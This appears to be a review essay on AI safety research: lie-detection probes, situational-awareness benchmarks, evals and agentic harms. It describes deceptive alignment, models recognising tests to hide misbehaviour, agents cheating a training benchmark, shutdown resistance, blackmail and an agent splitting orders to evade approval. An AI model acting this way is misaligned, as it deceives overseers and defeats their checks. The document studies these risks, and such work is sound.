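Results had improved by October. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on far more varied falsehoods. In the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had done badly, the new probes distinguished lying denials from honest ones with a score of 99.5%, where guessing would score 50%.

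A detector with a high score of this kind can still work poorly in practice. The score measures how well it ranks lies above honest answers, but a company has to choose a threshold for raising the alarm. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) scored 97.9%. When its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of innocent turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs in which an AI agent had falsified something. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. An agent that takes 100,000 innocent turns a day would set off 2,000 false alarms at the 2% setting, which somebody would have to investigate.

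Burns's prediction that lying leaves a trace has therefore held up better than his method for finding it. But the new probes are trained on falsehoods that people or other models can recognise. It is still unknown whether they would work on questions that nobody can check, which were Burns's reason for doing without labels.

### Evans and what models know about themselves

Evans studied deception by measuring the abilities it would require. In August 2024, he described to Trazzi the worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing and then pursues other goals once people are watching less closely. A model would struggle to do that if it didn't know what it was or when people were testing it.

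In *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans gives an example of situational awareness: a model inside ChatGPT that knows it is GPT-4, knows it is talking to a user in a web app, and can act sensibly on both facts. He and his colleagues built a dataset of about 12,000 questions in 17 tasks to measure these abilities, and tested 19 models on it.

Some questions ask a model for facts about itself. Others ask it to distinguish its own writing from a person's, or to work out whether text comes from its training or from a test. In one task, the prompt gives different instructions for humans and for AIs, such as to answer in English or in German, and the model has to work out which apply to it. This was surprisingly hard for many models.

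The hardest tasks require a model to go against patterns it learned in training. In one, it must write "0 1" fifty times and then continue with something very unlikely. In nearly all the text it was trained on, such a sequence would continue with more zeros and ones. Evans included these tasks because a deceptive model would need a similar ability to do something harmful for the first time after behaving helpfully in perhaps a million tests.

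The best model of the day, Claude 3.5, scored 54, and Evans put the realistic maximum at about 90. The best score had been rising by about 10 points a year, so he guessed that models would reach that maximum in roughly three years. He said that if a model outscored human experts, that would be a reason to look hard at its alignment and at whether developers could still trust their safety tests. He had not set a score at which people should consider a model dangerous.

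Evans interpreted the results cautiously. The original GPT-4, before any training as a chatbot, talked about AI in 15 of 20 answers when asked to describe itself, although the question never mentioned AI. Trazzi suggested that it might have seen many conversations between people and chatbots. Evans thought this sort of explanation was more likely than real self-knowledge. In his view, the questions probably resembled those people ask an AI, and the model was continuing the text as usual. He still found the result striking because he thought the training data contained few such conversations.

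### A rule that no example contains

Evans's other paper was about reasoning that a model never writes down. He and his colleagues chose a function, such as 3x + 1, and trained a model on pairs of numbers without naming the rule. Each training document held a single pair, such as f(2) = 7. That pair would also fit x + 5 or 4x − 1, so the model could learn the rule only by combining many documents. When the researchers then asked for f as computer code, the model could often write it, with no examples in the prompt and no room to work out the answer in writing. Other models trained on one coin toss at a time could identify whether the coin was biased.

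Trazzi raised a sceptic's objection that a language model already knows what simple functions are, so training may merely have attached the name f to one of them. Evans agreed that this could be part of the explanation, but said that the models had learned functions as unusual as x − 176 and had a little success when the data mixed two functions without naming either. Before the experiments, he had informally asked several alignment researchers whether they would work, and the researchers had said no for most of the results.

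Evans wanted to study this ability because developers might try to make a model safer by deleting dangerous facts from its training data. If hints remain across thousands of documents, a model that can combine them might recover the deleted facts without writing out any reasoning that people could check. He stressed that the abilities he had found were far too weak to do this.

Evans, who now directs the research group Truthful AI, mainly followed up by studying something else that models pick up without being told. He lists *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) among his highlights. He and his colleagues trained models on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, and the models went on to give harmful advice and deceive people in areas unrelated to code. Another 2025 paper from his group extended this to reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks also began to misbehave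 in other ways, which is a reason to take small cheats seriously even when they do no damage themselves.

### How the three chose their problems

Krueger chose people and let them decide much of what they worked on. Burns started from the systems he expected in the future and asked what would still work on them. He thought much alignment theory was too hard to verify and too focused on the worst case, and that researchers would learn little about later models from many of the experiments on current ones. He also thought too many researchers were working on a few ways of improving human supervision, and he wanted more of them to start from scratch. Trazzi recalled that Burns did this at a whiteboard, asking what would follow if an idea were true.

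Evans also spends time alone with pen and paper, but he starts from ideas that people discuss without defining. He looks for a definition that he can turn into an experiment, and says that years of experimenting with language models have helped him judge which experiments are worth running. His approach has made his claims easier to check than Burns's, because anyone can count how often a model names the right function, while there is no answer key for what a superhuman model knows.

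Evans found that AI companies and government institutes were more interested in situational awareness than academics were, because many academics doubted that such terms apply to language models at all. He advised writing up safety research as carefully as the best machine-learning papers, whether or not a journal or conference accepts it. Krueger had urged something similar in "Publish or Perish". Evans lists Krueger among the people he mentored in 2016, when the two wrote a paper with Jan Leike about an AI that has to give something up to find out its reward.

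## What did Alan Chan say about agentic systems and how to test them?

Max Kaufmann was Evans's research assistant in 2023, and was also interested in situational awareness and in what goes wrong when several AI systems interact. In May of that year, Trazzi recorded a conversation of over an hour between Kaufmann and Alan Chan, a doctoral student at Mila, because he thought it would be interesting to hear them discuss evals. Trazzi calls it "completely impromptu" and much more casual than his other episodes.

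Trazzi's 41 chapter titles do not show which guest made which point, or whether the other agreed. The titles name Chan only towards the end, and give a desire to reduce suffering and improve lives as the reason for his safety research. Chan gave fuller reasons in *Alan Chan*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. He thought a misaligned AI with superior intelligence would probably outcompete humans, and that even aligned systems might cause a catastrophe, for example by coming into conflict with one another.

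### Testing what a model does

An early chapter is about whether evals should measure actions instead of asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model would copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down. If the developer asks, a model trained to sound safe will say no whatever it would really do. An action test would put the model to work on a simulated company network, let it find out about the shutdown, and record what it did next. The choice of situation matters a great deal, and another chapter is about identifying the contexts in which dangerous behaviour is likely.

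Testing has moved in this direction. In episode 34 of AXRP (2024), a podcast about AI safety research, Beth Barnes of the testing organisation METR describes an eval as a procedure for having a model attempt a whole task rather than answer a set of questions. At the time, METR worked mostly on what models could do, because the main reason to think they were safe was that they could not do much harm. Barnes expected this to change once models became capable enough to be dangerous. The case for their safety would then have to rest on their alignment or on the developer's ability to control them, and both are harder to test.

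Models can also cheat on action tests. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* describes a benchmark in which an AI agent has to improve a basic model by training it further. An agent can instead download a better model that somebody else trained and submit it as its own. A judge therefore checks for cheating, and any run it flags gets the basic model's score. Agents have been getting better at both the training and the cheating, and without a reliable judge the benchmark would count both as progress.

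### Why passing a test proves little

The University of Oxford's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* compares AI evals to emissions tests for cars. The rules limited the pollutant measured in the test but did not forbid carmakers from lowering it only during the test. Carmakers wanted the cars they hoped to sell, some of which had big engines, to pass.

An AI developer can end up in the same position without meaning to cheat. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* discusses a system card, the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a model. The developer had run the same evals on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide training. If a developer keeps training until the model passes enough tests, the model it releases is bound to pass most of them. Suppose a test misses a particular fault 10% of the time, and the developer tries 20 versions of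 a model that all have the fault. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real snapshots resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, but a pass would still mean much less than it does for a model tested once. Developers could keep some tests back until training is over, though this works only if they don't then train against the results.

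A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them* lists this among the common failures of evals, along with unclear reporting and training to the test. The problem has grown since 2023. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, Irving says that newer models are more aware of evals.

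Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.2%. If a later version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.05%, even though the model's behaviour outside tests has not changed.

Real models may not behave like this, since a model can notice a test and still act as it would have anyway. Leike concluded that awareness of testing could not explain most of the improvement in Claude. But his team had to look inside the model and change its training data to find that out, and most evals examine only inputs and outputs. When a model fails a test, we still learn that it can misbehave in at least one situation. The episode has a chapter on evals as "an additional layer of security", which describes what they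 can do more accurately than calling them a certificate of safety would.

### Whom do evals persuade?

Another chapter title describes alignment as a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they paid for it. If a piece of alignment research cost $100 million and was worth $30 million to each of ten AI companies, it would be worth $300 million to them together. But a company that paid for the research alone would lose $70 million, so each would rather wait for another to do it. Krueger's case for coordination rests on a similar conflict between one developer's interests and those of all developers.

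Evals might make it easier for companies to agree on safety measures. In *Safety Evaluations and Standards for AI*, Barnes considered how a company could release a catastrophic system. It might wrongly think the system was safe, or it might know the risk and feel that a competitor was about to do something dangerous anyway. A good test would correct the mistake. It would also ease the competitive pressure, because companies could agree in advance how to protect any model that reached a certain result, and each would have less reason to fear that the others were cutting corners.

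That requires people to believe the tests and act on them. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by a critic involved with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evals make sense only alongside regulations that did not exist, and that they draw effort away from getting such regulations passed. The critic says the one-sentence statement on extinction that Krueger helped to start had been much more useful in the group's campaigns than technical results without context. But ControlAI now also tends to cite two tests of what models do, Palisade's report on models that resisted being shut down and Anthropic's on models that used blackmail, according to the critic. A striking example of bad behaviour seems able to persuade people who would ignore a test score.

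The guests also discussed researchers who attend FAccT, whom evals might not reach at all. FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where people present work on topics such as biased hiring software and faulty decisions about welfare benefits.

### Safety and fairness researchers

About 15 minutes into the episode, the chapters cover why people don't care about existential risk from AI. One is about whether AI safety is a "Pascal's mugging", an argument for acting on a tiny probability because the possible loss is enormous. Another covers the possibility that researchers who focus on immediate harms are rejecting speculative claims. Later chapters cover frustration with the lack of bridges between the two communities, and going to each other's conferences as a way to build them.

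The distrust went beyond fairness researchers. Krueger says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

In June 2023, a month after the episode, Chan took a paper to FAccT, a conference in Chicago for fairness researchers. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) asked these researchers to prepare for AI systems that act with less and less human direction. Krueger was one of the 22 authors and helped to set the paper's direction. None of Trazzi's chapter titles mentions the paper. The closest titles are for the chapter on agency, strategic awareness and planning, and the last chapter,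 on Chan's work at the time.

### What makes a system agentic?

The paper treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact** is how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
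- **Goal-directedness** is how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is how far its decisions depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or involve predictions about the distant future.

A spam filter and an agent that runs a company's purchasing differ on all four, though the filter scores above zero on at least one.

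| | Spam filter | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Underspecification** | Learns which words suggest spam, but can only sort messages | Gets the instruction to keep the factory supplied cheaply and chooses the suppliers, amounts and dates |
| **Directness of impact** | Moves a message to a folder, where the user can still find it | Signs contracts and pays for goods |
| **Goal-directedness** | Its training reduced sorting errors | Pursues lower costs across everything it does |
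| **Long-term planning** | Judges each message separately | Buys steel now because it expects the price to rise in spring |

The combination matters because a limit on one characteristic may not hold if the others are high. Suppose the company requires a manager to approve every order above $10,000, which makes the agent's impact less direct. An agent that needs $45,000 of steel and has learned that approval causes delays could place five orders of $9,000. It could do this without being told to avoid the manager, because its instructions don't specify how to buy the steel.

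Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but they do only what their makers intended and affect only the product in front of them, so the researchers do not count them as agents. They also set aside consciousness and moral standing, and a system could score highly on all four characteristics without feeling anything.

### The harms it expected

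Some of the harms are slow and spread across society. No single decision looks important, so nobody steps in until the damage is hard to undo. The paper mentions evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have helped push up rents across the United States. Its larger concern is social media companies that use reinforcement learning to choose what people see. A system trained to maximise a user's attention over many months can succeed by finding posts the user likes or by changing what the user likes. Krueger had published research on this incentive in 2020, and YouTube and Facebook were already using such systems.

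Chan and colleagues also expected people to lose some of their collective power to run their communities. If a city let agents set its bus routes, rents and benefits, residents could still elect a council, but it would have less to decide. The few companies that controlled the agents would gain power. Krueger returned to this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Chan and colleagues added that more agentic systems would probably cause harms nobody had yet identified, which is plausible but too vague to help a regulator much.

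They thought companies would build such systems regardless, because a system that needs less supervision is cheaper and may find solutions that people would miss. Armies would fear falling behind, and researchers wanted the prestige. Agency might even emerge by accident as models improved. In response to the objection that AI researchers had often been too optimistic about the pace of progress, they claimed only that larger models and more data would probably produce systems appreciably more agentic than those of 2023. Their examples included AutoGPT, a program that strung together calls to GPT-4. The forecast was right and, if anything, too modest, since agents now train other models, as the benchmark from Seoul shows.

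### Who is responsible?

Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people who design a system, profit from it and label its data. Chan and colleagues agree that people overlook this human work, but argue that if everyone assumes machines cannot have agency, nobody will notice when people hand their own agency over to a machine. They also reject the view that designers fully control what their systems do, since developers often cannot predict how a model they train will carry out a task.

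However, lack of control does not excuse the people behind an AI system. The paper compares them to an employer, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. In the purchasing example, the company would be responsible for the five orders even though no manager had seen them. Chan and colleagues want to hold developers, companies and regulators accountable, and to change the pressures on them, such as a company culture that rewards rapid release.

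A related complaint is that talk of agency and future harms takes attention away from people whom algorithms are hurting today. The paper presents its work as a continuation of fairness research, which already tried to anticipate harms, and says that understating what systems can do is a mistake, as is exaggerating it. This is a good answer where the harms overlap, as they do with rents and social media, and the same groups are often the first to suffer. It is weaker for dangers that have not appeared yet, because work on those can still take time and money away from present victims, and the paper offers no way to decide how much each should get.

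Chan and colleagues also deny that planning for agentic systems means accepting them as inevitable. A person can campaign to ban certain uses while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails. They favoured restrictions on deployment, though they expected hype and investment to overcome most of the resistance.

### Agent infrastructure

Chan's later work focuses on limiting the damage agents can do. In AXRP episode *38.1* (2024), he describes agent infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside an AI agent that shape how it deals with people, businesses and other agents. This infrastructure is for the period after a model's release, when the agent deals with strangers who have not tested it, whereas evals assess the model before release.

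One part of it is an agent ID, which would identify an agent and its owner to others, rather like a car's number plate. A steel supplier that received an order from the purchasing agent could look up the company behind it and refuse to trade if there was none. If the agent then cancelled hundreds of orders at the last minute, the supplier would know whom to bill, and other suppliers could recognise the agent when it approached them. This would put into practice the paper's requirement that somebody answer for what an agent does.

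An agent's ID is useful only if it is hard to forge and enough businesses require it, and even then it does not make the agent behave well. Agent infrastructure has its own coordination problem, because a supplier that turned away agents without IDs would lose sales to rivals that accepted them.

By 2026 Chan was at GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI, and had turned to what happens when AI systems do AI research. At the workshop in Seoul he argued that automation multiplies the available research labour, which should speed up progress. New capabilities of every kind would then arrive faster than safety researchers and governments could deal with them. Oversight would also get worse, because many checks depend on people taking part in the work. Agent IDs would help little with that, since an AI company already knows whose agents are doing its research. Its staff would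 need a way to check work that the agents produce faster than anyone can read it.
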